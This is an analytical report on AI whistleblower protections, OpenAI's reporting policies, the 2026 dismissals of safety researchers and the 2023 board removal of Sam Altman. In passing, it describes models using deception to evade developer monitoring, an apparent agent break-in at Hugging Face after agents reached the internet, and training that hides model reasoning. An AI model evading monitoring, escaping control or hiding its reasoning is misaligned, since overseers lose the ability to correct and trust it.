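- theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or tampering with them, that leads to death, injury or property damage;
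- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

A safety researcher almost certainly qualifies as a covered employee, but an engineer who builds training software and happens to discover a danger may not. California's older whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting that the company has broken the law, but not necessarily for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

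To be protected when they raise concerns, covered employees need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's safety and transparency rules.

To meet the threshold for a catastrophic risk, a model would have to contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It would have to do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. The Hugging Face break-in was a cyberattack of this kind, but nothing public suggests that it did damage on that scale. An employee who reported a similar escape would have to argue that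 it could have caused that much harm.

Reporting a breach of SB 53 is often easier, because the employee does not have to predict a disaster. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A researcher who finds that the company skipped a test its framework requires can report the omission even if the model seems harmless.

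#### Who can receive a report

The law protects covered employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect employees who report to journalists or outside safety groups.

It does not mention directors either. A letter to the whole board should qualify, since the board has authority over everyone in the company. A letter to one director is less certain, because a single director cannot give orders to anyone, and an independent director is not an employee. Courts must interpret the act liberally, which would help someone who had confided in one director, but it is safer to write to the whole board or send the attorney general a copy.

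#### The anonymous channel and the board

A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must let covered employees report anonymously. The employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or a violation. Each month the company must tell the employee how its investigation is going and what it has done in response.

At least once a quarter, the company must also share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors. Directors therefore see concerns that the chief executive might not have thought worth their time. But the duty covers only reports made through the anonymous process, so a concern raised with a manager may never reach them. Even an anonymous report can take up to three months to reach the directors. If an employee had reported anonymously in late May that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet, the directors might not have read the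 report until after the July break-in.

If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the report with that person. But this rule does not forbid sharing it, so an accused chief executive could still hear about it from a colleague. The law does not specify who should investigate, and nearly every manager who might do so works for the chief executive. A board could solve this problem by sending such reports directly to a committee of independent directors with its own lawyer.

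#### When the company retaliates

An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that their protected report was probably a contributing factor in what the company did to them. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons. That is much harder to meet than the usual civil standard, so an employee should win a close case.

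A judge can also issue an order before the trial if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. The company cannot suspend the order by appealing, but it can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

Reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public records law, but the attorney general can pass them to other officials. The attorney general must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but this list does not include the risk of exposing the employee. The annual public summaries, which begin in January 2027, must protect employees' confidentiality.

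In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) still called the law a step forward because it protects internal reporting and requires companies to tell employees about their rights.

### Europe, New York and Congress

The European Union protects more people than California does. Its whistleblower directive covers contractors, job applicants, former employees, shareholders and directors as well as current staff. It also protects some disclosures to the press or to civil society groups. In an appendix to its reporting policy, OpenAI (2026) lists three situations in which this protection may apply:

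- the person reported the problem to the company or an authority, and neither took appropriate action in time;
- the person reasonably believes that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest;
- the person reasonably believes that going to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* lists the EU's AI Act and SB 53 as laws that mandate whistleblower protections. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports that a company has broken the AI Act. But OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, all outside the EU, so most of their senior technical staff cannot rely on the directive.

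New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents from January 2027. It has no whistleblower protections like SB 53's, so employees in New York depend on the state's general labour law.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would protect staff in every state. AIWI reported in January 2026 that Congress had not passed it, and warned that existing whistleblower laws might not cover some safety concerns, especially outside California.

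### What the companies have published

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its reporting policy, according to AIWI. By January 2026, Anthropic had published a policy for reporting breaches of its own safety framework, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no reporting policy. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said its policy was private because it applies only to xAI employees. But most workplace policies apply only to a company's employees, and people deciding whether to join xAI might want to read its policy first.

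An unpublished whistleblowing policy may still be a good one. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies said they explicitly protect employees who report concerns in good faith, even if they are not certain. But outsiders can check a company's answer only if it has published its policy.

OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one in January 2026. The new policy prohibits retaliation, covers contractors, and states that staff can go to the authorities without informing the company first. It separates misconduct, such as fraud or leaking, from AI safety concerns, such as a missing safeguard. If a misconduct report is credible, an investigator collects documents, interviews people and decides whether somebody broke a rule. Safety concerns go to OpenAI's Compliance team, which consults experts. The team may then decide that the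 right people have already considered the matter, or pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the SSC. OpenAI does not regard this process as a formal investigation.

There is a reasonable case for treating safety concerns differently from misconduct, since many are honest disagreements in which nobody has done anything wrong. OpenAI also treats deliberate breaches of its safety policies as misconduct. But its definition of misconduct includes using communication channels the company has not approved. If a researcher used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to warn a colleague that a test was dangerous, OpenAI's rules would provide for a formal investigation of the message but only an informal review of the test.

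AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published, but found several gaps. For example, the policy gives employees no way to appeal to the SSC if they disagree with the outcome. It also doesn't commit OpenAI to the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, or to a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI may do these things in practice.

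The 2026 policy is also less definite in places than the 2024 one. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) described a process for sending some kinds of concern directly to the board's audit committee, while under the 2026 policy, whether a concern goes there depends on how serious the allegations are. The 2024 policy also forbade staff to try to identify anyone who had reported anonymously. The main text of the 2026 policy does not repeat this ban, though OpenAI states that it has no access to data that would reveal the person's identity.

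A company's promise not to retaliate may also be hard to enforce. Most American technology companies employ people "at will", meaning the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI warned that unless a policy explicitly creates legal rights, employees may have only the protection the law already gives them.

### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to sign a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company) or risk losing their equity, according to an investigation by the news site Vox recounted in Tabnak's *نامه افشاگرانه کارمندان شرکتهای هوش مصنوعی*. Altman said that he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had removed the term from its exit documents. It was unclear whether some former employees were still bound by it. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his equity, but few people would do the same, or risk most of their savings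 to find out whether a court would enforce such an agreement.

In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). They alleged that the company's severance and non-disclosure terms were illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley then wrote to OpenAI about whether it was keeping staff from taking concerns to federal authorities, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI (2026) now tells current and former employees that they may make legally protected disclosures to government agencies but may not otherwise reveal trade secrets. It cites the technology's importance for US national security as a reason for this limit.

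In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* printed the full text. The signatories argued that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated, so laws that protect people who report illegal acts would not help. They asked companies to:

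- stop using agreements that prevent criticism about risks;
- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, regular question-and-answer sessions with the board, and office hours with its leaders, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company also pointed to its new Safety and Security Committee and agreed that rigorous debate was essential. These channels gave employees real opportunities to speak, but anyone who questioned a director in front of colleagues was not anonymous. The committee's members at the time also included company employees.

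SB 53 has since given safety staff in California an anonymous channel that reaches directors. California has still not met the letter's most controversial request, which was to protect staff who go public. OpenAI's objection to that request is reasonable, because an employee can be wrong about a danger and a company cannot make a trade secret secret again once it is public. The EU's conditions offer a compromise, because they usually require employees to try an official route before going public, unless the danger is urgent or that route is unsafe.

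### Two earlier dismissals

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on its Superalignment team. Silicon reported that the company had conducted an internal investigation and accused them of leaking, but that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

*OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, discusses the account Aschenbrenner later gave. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. After a security incident, he shared the memo with board members, and human resources formally warned him for doing so. OpenAI later dismissed him, officially for sending a safety planning document to outside researchers. Aschenbrenner said he had removed sensitive details first and that colleagues often shared documents this way. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to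 his dismissal.

The formal warning should concern a board more than the dismissal does. OpenAI may have had good reasons to punish an employee for sending a document to outsiders, but directors are not outsiders, and they need to know if the company's security is poor. If Aschenbrenner's account is right, the directors who received his memo should have had the warning withdrawn and made sure managers knew why. Otherwise, other employees would conclude that writing to the board was dangerous.

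In early 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, according to a Wall Street Journal report that KFGO summarised. OpenAI said the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". It would help to know whether the colleague complained before or after she objected to the plan. SB 53 would probably not have protected her objection, because erotica is not a catastrophic risk.

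### The October 2026 dismissals

Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak spent the summer of 2026 trying to preserve monitorability, and both often worked with people outside OpenAI, including Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Greenblatt had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid building models that write down less of their reasoning. Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal in August. Balesni said he talked to a director and a senior executive about it, got OpenAI's permission to discuss it with Greenblatt, and removed company secrets before sharing it with him.

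Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak talked with him on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that a new technique had made OpenAI's latest model more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security team questioned Balesni, Korbak and their colleague Jasmine Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that Greenblatt was the source. They found that some of the researchers' Signal chats with him were set to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

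The three said they had never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denied being the source. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told Balesni he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work, had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier, and had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI later told The Wall Street Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, which makes the reason for her dismissal harder to understand.

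OpenAI denied that it had dismissed the three for raising safety concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI told NPR that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said that using Signal, which was not an approved channel, was not the only reason for the dismissals.

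#### The letter to OpenAI

The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October, and news reports differ on who received it. KJZZ describes it as a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, while The Indian Express (2026) names only the SSC. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* gives the fullest list: board members, the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The three therefore wrote to directors and senior safety staff at the same time.

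OpenAI had already dismissed the safety researchers when they released their open letter, so the letter cannot have been the reason. Their earlier contacts with directors matter more. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said they had communicated with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". If so, at least one director may know whether the company had approved some of the conduct for which it later dismissed them.

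The letter also asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Thezvi notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Clear rules would protect both the researchers and the company, because an employee who had read them could not later claim to have misunderstood.

### Telling retaliation from enforcement

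An employee who broke a confidentiality rule may still have been dismissed for their opinions, so proving the breach does not show that the company acted fairly. The useful test, which SB 53 also applies, is whether the company would have dismissed the employee if they had never raised a concern.

OpenAI's written policy had listed the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct since January 2026, months before the dismissals. Several official inquiries were under way, so the company also had good reason to care about disappearing messages, which can destroy evidence. But Korbak said that such messages are a basic security precaution throughout Silicon Valley. If executives and other researchers also used them and kept their jobs, the rule would explain very little about the dismissals.

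Suppose that 200 OpenAI employees used Signal for work and 20 of them had openly criticised the company. If OpenAI had chosen three of the 200 at random, the probability that all three were critics would be 20/200 × 19/199 × 18/198, or about 1 in 1,150. Such a result would be hard to attribute to chance.

It would still not prove retaliation, because leak investigators do not choose people at random. OpenAI's investigators apparently started with Greenblatt, and the employees who talked to him were likely to be safety researchers with strong opinions, so even an honest investigation could have led mainly to critics. A better comparison would be with the other employees the security team questioned. If some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt but had not criticised OpenAI, whether they kept their jobs would be important evidence.

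The reasons a company gives, and when it gives them, are also evidence. A company that has caught somebody leaking can usually identify the document and the date. The three researchers said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private. That protects employees as well as the company, but it doesn't justify withholding the details from the employees themselves. As thezvi points out, Aschenbrenner was told exactly what he had supposedly done, and the explanation made OpenAI look worse. After that experience, a company may prefer to be vague the next time, whether or not its reasons are good.

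If the three researchers sued under SB 53, their conversations with METR and Greenblatt would probably not count as protected reports, so they would have to rely on the concerns they had raised with managers and executives. They would also have to show that they had reasonable cause to believe the loss of monitorability was a specific and substantial danger or a breach of SB 53's rules. OpenAI could argue that the loss was a long-term research problem. If the researchers showed reasonable cause, and that their warnings had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence of the misconduct it has so far described only in general terms.

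The public evidence does not settle whether OpenAI acted on a pretext. The company had a real leak to investigate and a rule against unapproved channels, but it has not publicly shown that any of the three leaked anything. The lack of written reasons counts against OpenAI, though it could also reflect cautious legal advice.

### Who could judge

OpenAI's management cannot judge the case impartially, because it made the decision and the researchers had criticised its work. The company's internal procedure does not solve this problem, because under the 2026 policy investigators report their findings to the appropriate manager, who has a say in the punishment. The security investigations team that questioned the researchers is also one of the teams to which employees can report misconduct, including retaliation.

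Most outsiders cannot see the evidence. The House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissing them. They requested answers by 13 November, but individual members of Congress cannot force a company to answer. METR knows what Korbak told its own staff, but it was involved in the events and has since hired Greenblatt.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can demand documents and is independent of both sides in the employment dispute. But he is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so the company could argue that he had a motive to believe its critics. A court would be more clearly neutral, and it could examine confidential evidence without publishing it and question witnesses under oath. But a final judgment could take years, and other employees would have decided whether it was safe to speak well before then.

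Independent directors could act much faster. They can see company secrets and hire an outside law firm that reports to them instead of to management. The SSC's members would also understand why the researchers thought monitorability was important. But the director Balesni discussed his proposal with would be a witness, and so would have to stand aside. The law firm should not do other work for OpenAI, and it would need access to the cases of employees the company had questioned but not dismissed.

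The best time for directors to step in is before a dismissal. A board could require the company to get approval from the independent directors before dismissing anyone who had raised a serious safety concern in the previous year. Some employees might then file weak concerns to protect their jobs, and a slow review could leave someone who had leaked confidential information inside the company. To limit both risks, the directors could review only whether the company would have dismissed an employee who had done the same thing but raised no concern. They could finish within two weeks, while the employee stayed on full pay without access to the company's systems.

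## When directors doubt what the chief executive tells them

A director who hears a complaint about a company usually asks the chief executive about it, but the answer is hard to rely on if the complaint is that the chief executive misleads people. OpenAI's independent directors faced this problem in the autumn of 2023, and witnesses in Elon Musk's lawsuit have since testified about much of what the directors knew.

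### What candour requires

A candid chief executive tells directors what they need to know early enough to be useful, and corrects anything they said that they later find was wrong. Directors often do not know what to ask, so answering their questions truthfully is not enough. A chief executive who keeps quiet about a failed safety test when the board is about to discuss the release has misled the directors, even if everything in the board papers is accurate.

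Other failings can look like a lack of candour. Suppose directors believe that a new model has been through a safety review, and then learn that no review took place. There are several possible explanations:

- **Disagreement.** The chief executive had argued openly that the model did not need a review, and some directors missed the discussion. The board can simply overrule the chief executive.
- **Optimism.** The chief executive had said the review would be finished by the launch, and believed it. The board should ask what such forecasts rest on.
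- **Poor communication.** The safety lead had reported on a different model, and the chief executive passed on the mistake. The board should ask for the original document next time.
- **Deception.** The chief executive knew there had been no review and said otherwise, or found out later and let the directors go on believing it.

The difference between a chief executive who communicates poorly and one who deceives lies mostly in what they knew, which directors cannot observe. But directors can see whether the executive corrects misunderstandings. An honest executive who discovers one usually corrects it before anyone complains. Directors can also look at many incidents together, because a poor communicator's mistakes sometimes embarrass or harm them, while a deceptive executive's "mistakes" nearly always work in their favour.

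### Sutskever's memo

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had been thinking about removing Sam Altman for at least a year before the board voted in November 2023. He said in a deposition that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. After several directors left in quick succession, Sutskever and the three remaining independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, held four of the six votes.

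Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner testified the directors' decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns. After some discussion, the independent directors asked him for evidence. Sutskever thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots.

Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He believed Altman should be dismissed. He wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who was also on the board.

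Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the three independent directors. He said that if Altman had learned of their discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." Sutskever used a self-deleting email because he was afraid of leaks. His fear was understandable, but directors who may have to defend a decision need to keep the document they based it on. A copy survived, and Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever about it page by page.

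Mira Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots and many of the claims. Some of the claims had passed through several people. For instance, Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it, or ask Brockman about Murati's claim that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman. He said it had not occurred to him because he fully believed what Murati told him.

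Sutskever had witnessed some of it himself. He said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, then a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Pachocki could have confirmed or denied his part of this account in a few minutes.

Other complaints in the memo were not about honesty. One concerned Dario Amodei, who before leaving to found Anthropic had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. That may have been weak management, but it did not deceive a director, and a careful reader would have judged it separately.

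### What the witnesses said under oath

Murati's testimony is stronger evidence than Sutskever's account of what she had told him. She said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was at times deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Lawyers also asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth when he said OpenAI's legal team had cleared a model to skip the safety board, a claim that was part of the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. She answered "no", Futurism's *Under Oath* reported.

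But Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. This is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's testimony, reported in Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Both accounts could be true, since an executive can discuss removing a boss and still decide that it would do more harm than good. If she did want him to stay, her account of his conduct is more believable, because she was not trying to justify his dismissal.

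Toner told the court there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight. McCauley's testimony about the directors' doubts fits this account. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, said the board had voiced "extreme concern" that the company released ChatGPT without any communication with it. That supports Toner's complaint about the launch.

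Almost every witness had something at stake. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Murati runs a competing start-up. Toner and McCauley lost their seats when Altman returned, and had their own decision to defend. After Toner published an article that praised Anthropic, Sutskever and Altman discussed asking her to leave the board. If she knew about that discussion, she may have had an earlier grievance.

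Sutskever confirmed that the memo stated his view at the time, though he could easily have played it down and had a financial interest in doing so. He told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and in his deposition he guessed that the company was paying his lawyers. He had also supported Altman's return.

#### Altman's reply

Altman told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as people who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he did not know what they had said but did not agree with it. He would not concede that the board had dismissed him for lying, and attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). When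 Molo reminded him that the board's stated reason was a lack of consistent candour, he replied, "I do have doubts that was the full reason" (Daily Journal, a legal newspaper).

Members of OpenAI's new board defended Altman in May 2024. Replying to the former directors Toner and McCauley, they wrote that in six months of almost daily contact they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" (D'Cruze, 2024, *OpenAI board defends CEO Sam Altman against allegations made by former members*). Their account is real evidence, because they had dealt with him directly. But it covers a period when he knew that directors were watching his candour closely, so we can infer little from it about his candour in 2023. A board that an executive was successfully misleading would also find the executive forthcoming.

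### What the missing checks undermine

In his memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and named a third, Peter Welinder, as a witness. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he said he knew of nobody on the board who had spoken to Welinder and did not know whether anyone had followed up with the other two. The independent directors may have made inquiries that he never heard about. But he called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience, and at the trial he described the attempt to remove Altman as a "Hail Mary", a desperate long throw in American football.

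The missing checks weaken the memo's individual claims most. The directors had little reason to believe the stories about Y Combinator and Stripe until somebody had asked Lightcap and Brockman about them. The missing checks also weaken the claim of a "pattern", because incidents form a pattern only if the evidence for them is reasonably independent.

Suppose directors initially believe there is a one-in-five chance that their chief executive is deceiving them, or odds of 1 to 4. They then learn of five incidents, each twice as likely if the chief executive is deceptive. If five unconnected witnesses report them, the odds double five times and reach 32 to 4, and the probability of deception rises to about 89%.

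If one colleague reports all five, the directors have to consider that this person may hold a grudge or have misread the chief executive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the colleague would have told the same five stories about an honest executive. The stories can multiply the odds by ten at most, so the probability cannot go above about 71%, however many screenshots the colleague supplies. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a short conversation with McGrew might have been more useful to the directors than another fifty pages from Murati.

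The directors' own experience does not depend on the memo. Toner, for example, knew without being told that she had received no notice of ChatGPT. Murati has since confirmed the central accusation first-hand. Amodei also kept notes on Altman, which appear alongside Sutskever's memos in a New Yorker investigation that Semafor summarised in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Amodei runs OpenAI's main competitor, but he left OpenAI years before Murati handed over her screenshots, so his notes are at least partly independent of them.

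The combined testimony makes it likely that Altman gave senior colleagues conflicting accounts and left directors without information they should have had. It is much less clear that he set out to deceive the board. The case is stronger now than it was in November 2023, when the directors had to decide without Murati's sworn testimony, but they could have obtained much of this evidence sooner by asking.

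### Altman's outside investments

A chief executive's candour is easiest to test on personal investments. Directors can ask for a signed list of shareholdings and have a lawyer check it, without having to guess at anyone's intentions.

In 2023 OpenAI's directors apparently had no such list that satisfied them. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by the Indian newspaper Mint, some of the directors who dismissed Altman felt that, without disclosures about his start-ups, they could not tell how he might profit from deals he pursued for OpenAI. Toner has said that Altman did not tell the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

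Most large companies pay their chief executive partly in shares and restrict outside stakes, so that the executive gets richer when the company does well. Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, which paid him a salary of $66,000 in 2024. His wealth is in other companies. He acquired stakes in hundreds of start-ups while running Y Combinator, and has borrowed against them to invest in more. He told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. Molo pointed out at the trial that Altman had not mentioned an indirect interest through another company, the kind of omission that can mislead listeners even when the answer is accurate.

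Altman is among the largest investors in Helion, a nuclear fusion start-up, and put in $375 million in 2021. According to the Journal, he proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in a funding round that would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion in January 2025. The round would have raised the paper value of every 1% of Helion from $54 million to about $350 million, ignoring the dilution from new shares.

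OpenAI turned the investment down but signed a contract that lets it buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035. Helion has cited this contract to potential investors. Altman had recused himself from OpenAI's decisions about Helion, and he left Helion's board in March 2026.

OpenAI's refusal suggests that its controls worked at least partly. But recusal only keeps an executive out of the decision, and the employees who assessed the Helion proposal still worked for the man who had made it. Some of them stayed out of an internal chat channel about the deal because they worried that their messages might end up in court. Directors who want an honest assessment of such a proposal should assign it to people who report to the audit committee for that task.

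Altman's conflict of interest over Helion was widely known, but the Journal was the first to report publicly that his family office held shares in Stoke Space, a rocket company he wanted OpenAI to buy or control. It is unclear whether the directors already knew. Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate. OpenAI's board says it has strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and assigned an audit committee to review conflicts. It has not published the policy, so outsiders cannot tell whether Altman has to list what he owns through a family office or another fund.

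### The argument for dismissing first

The case for dismissing Altman without an investigation goes roughly like this:

1. A board depends on its chief executive's word for most of what it knows.
2. The directors no longer trusted Altman's word.
3. An investigation would have alerted him, and he could then have blocked it.
4. So they had to dismiss him before investigating.

A board depends on the chief executive for information at ordinary meetings, but less so once it becomes suspicious. It can then go directly to staff, records and outside lawyers. OpenAI's directors included a chief scientist who could have told them which records to ask for, but they were part-time and had none of the embedded evaluators or committee briefings that OpenAI has now.

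The directors had genuinely lost trust in Altman, but their distrust reflected their own judgment as well as his conduct. If distrust alone justified removal, a persuasive rival could bring down an honest chief executive by frightening three directors. The best answer is that a board does not have to prove deceit. Directors who honestly cannot rely on what they hear cannot do their job, whoever is to blame, and the law leaves the choice of chief executive to them. But this justifies replacing a chief executive only after a reasonable effort to find out whether the distrust is deserved.

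The fear of alerting Altman is the hardest part to dismiss. He had a vote on the board, many allies and control over the staff an investigator would need, and new directors might have overturned the majority against him. But some checks would not have alerted anybody. An outside lawyer could have read the memo, marked what was second-hand and asked for the safety board's records as part of a routine review. Once interviews had to begin, the directors could have suspended Altman on full pay. The directors in the Delaware supermarket case suspended their chief executive before dismissing him.

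Suspending him would also have been risky, because staff might have treated it as a dismissal and a suspended chief executive can still call investors. But the directors could then have said truthfully that they had received serious allegations and were investigating them, whereas after dismissing him they had to defend a conclusion. The argument supports secrecy at the start and quick action afterwards, and the directors could have had both by suspending him.

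### How a sound inquiry runs

An inquiry into a chief executive's honesty has to work without the chief executive's help, and its findings have to convince people who like the chief executive. It usually goes through these steps:

1. The board appoints a special committee of directors who are neither witnesses nor close to the chief executive.
2. The committee hires its own lawyers, from a firm that does not work for management.
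3. The lawyers secure emails, chat messages and board papers, and stop any automatic deletion, before the chief executive hears of the inquiry.
4. They interview the people who saw or heard each event themselves, and then put the allegations to the chief executive and listen to the reply.
5. They write down what the evidence shows on each allegation, including where it is inconclusive, and the full board reads it before deciding.

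OpenAI's board would have had no uninvolved director to put on the committee. Two of its six directors were the subjects of the memos, and another had written them. The other three believed that Altman had misled them, so they were potential witnesses too. The board could have asked a retired judge to lead the inquiry, or elected a new independent director to do so.

The interview with the chief executive matters for accuracy as much as for fairness. Altman might have produced a message showing that he had told a director about the fund, or that a lawyer had given him the advice he passed on to Murati. If he had been unable to answer, the directors' case would have been much stronger.

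### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI held its inquiry after the board had dismissed Altman and he had returned. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, made up the committee. They interviewed several law firms and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale, as OpenAI (2023) announced in December. Over about three months, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including one with Sutskever.

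In March 2024 OpenAI published a few paragraphs summarising WilmerHale's findings on Altman's dismissal. WilmerHale found that the board dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It criticised the old board for acting in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

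The summary omits the most important finding, whether Altman misled the directors. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement, which accused him of not being consistently candid, "accurately recounted" the board's decision and reasons. The firm therefore believed that this was why the directors had acted, which is difficult to reconcile with Altman's later doubts about their full reason. It did not publicly decide whether the accusation was true. Its conclusion that his conduct "did not mandate removal" does not clear him either, because most conduct that would justify dismissing someone does not require it.

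Taylor and Summers had taken no part in the events, and Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. But Altman testified that he had agreed to return only if the old board was replaced by one that "would work with me". A finding that he had lied would have reopened a crisis that the new directors had joined to end. That does not show that they influenced the lawyers, but it makes it more important that others can read the reasoning.

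It is unclear how much of WilmerHale's investigation into Sam Altman's ouster from OpenAI was put in writing. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024), the lawyers "submitted their report" on the day that Taylor spoke to journalists, and OpenAI chose not to publish it. OpenAI's own summary mentions only that WilmerHale briefed the committee several times. Lawyers often prefer to brief a board orally, because an opponent in a lawsuit could obtain a written report. But if the findings were only given orally, directors who join later have to rely on the memories of Taylor and Summers, and Summers has since left the board.

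The review did little to help OpenAI in court. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which the company relied. The jury would then have needed a "mini-trial" on the investigation itself. She did not find that the review was biased or careless. But Musk had complained that OpenAI was disclosing only selected parts of privileged material, and a company that keeps an investigator's reasoning private has little reason to expect others to accept the conclusion.

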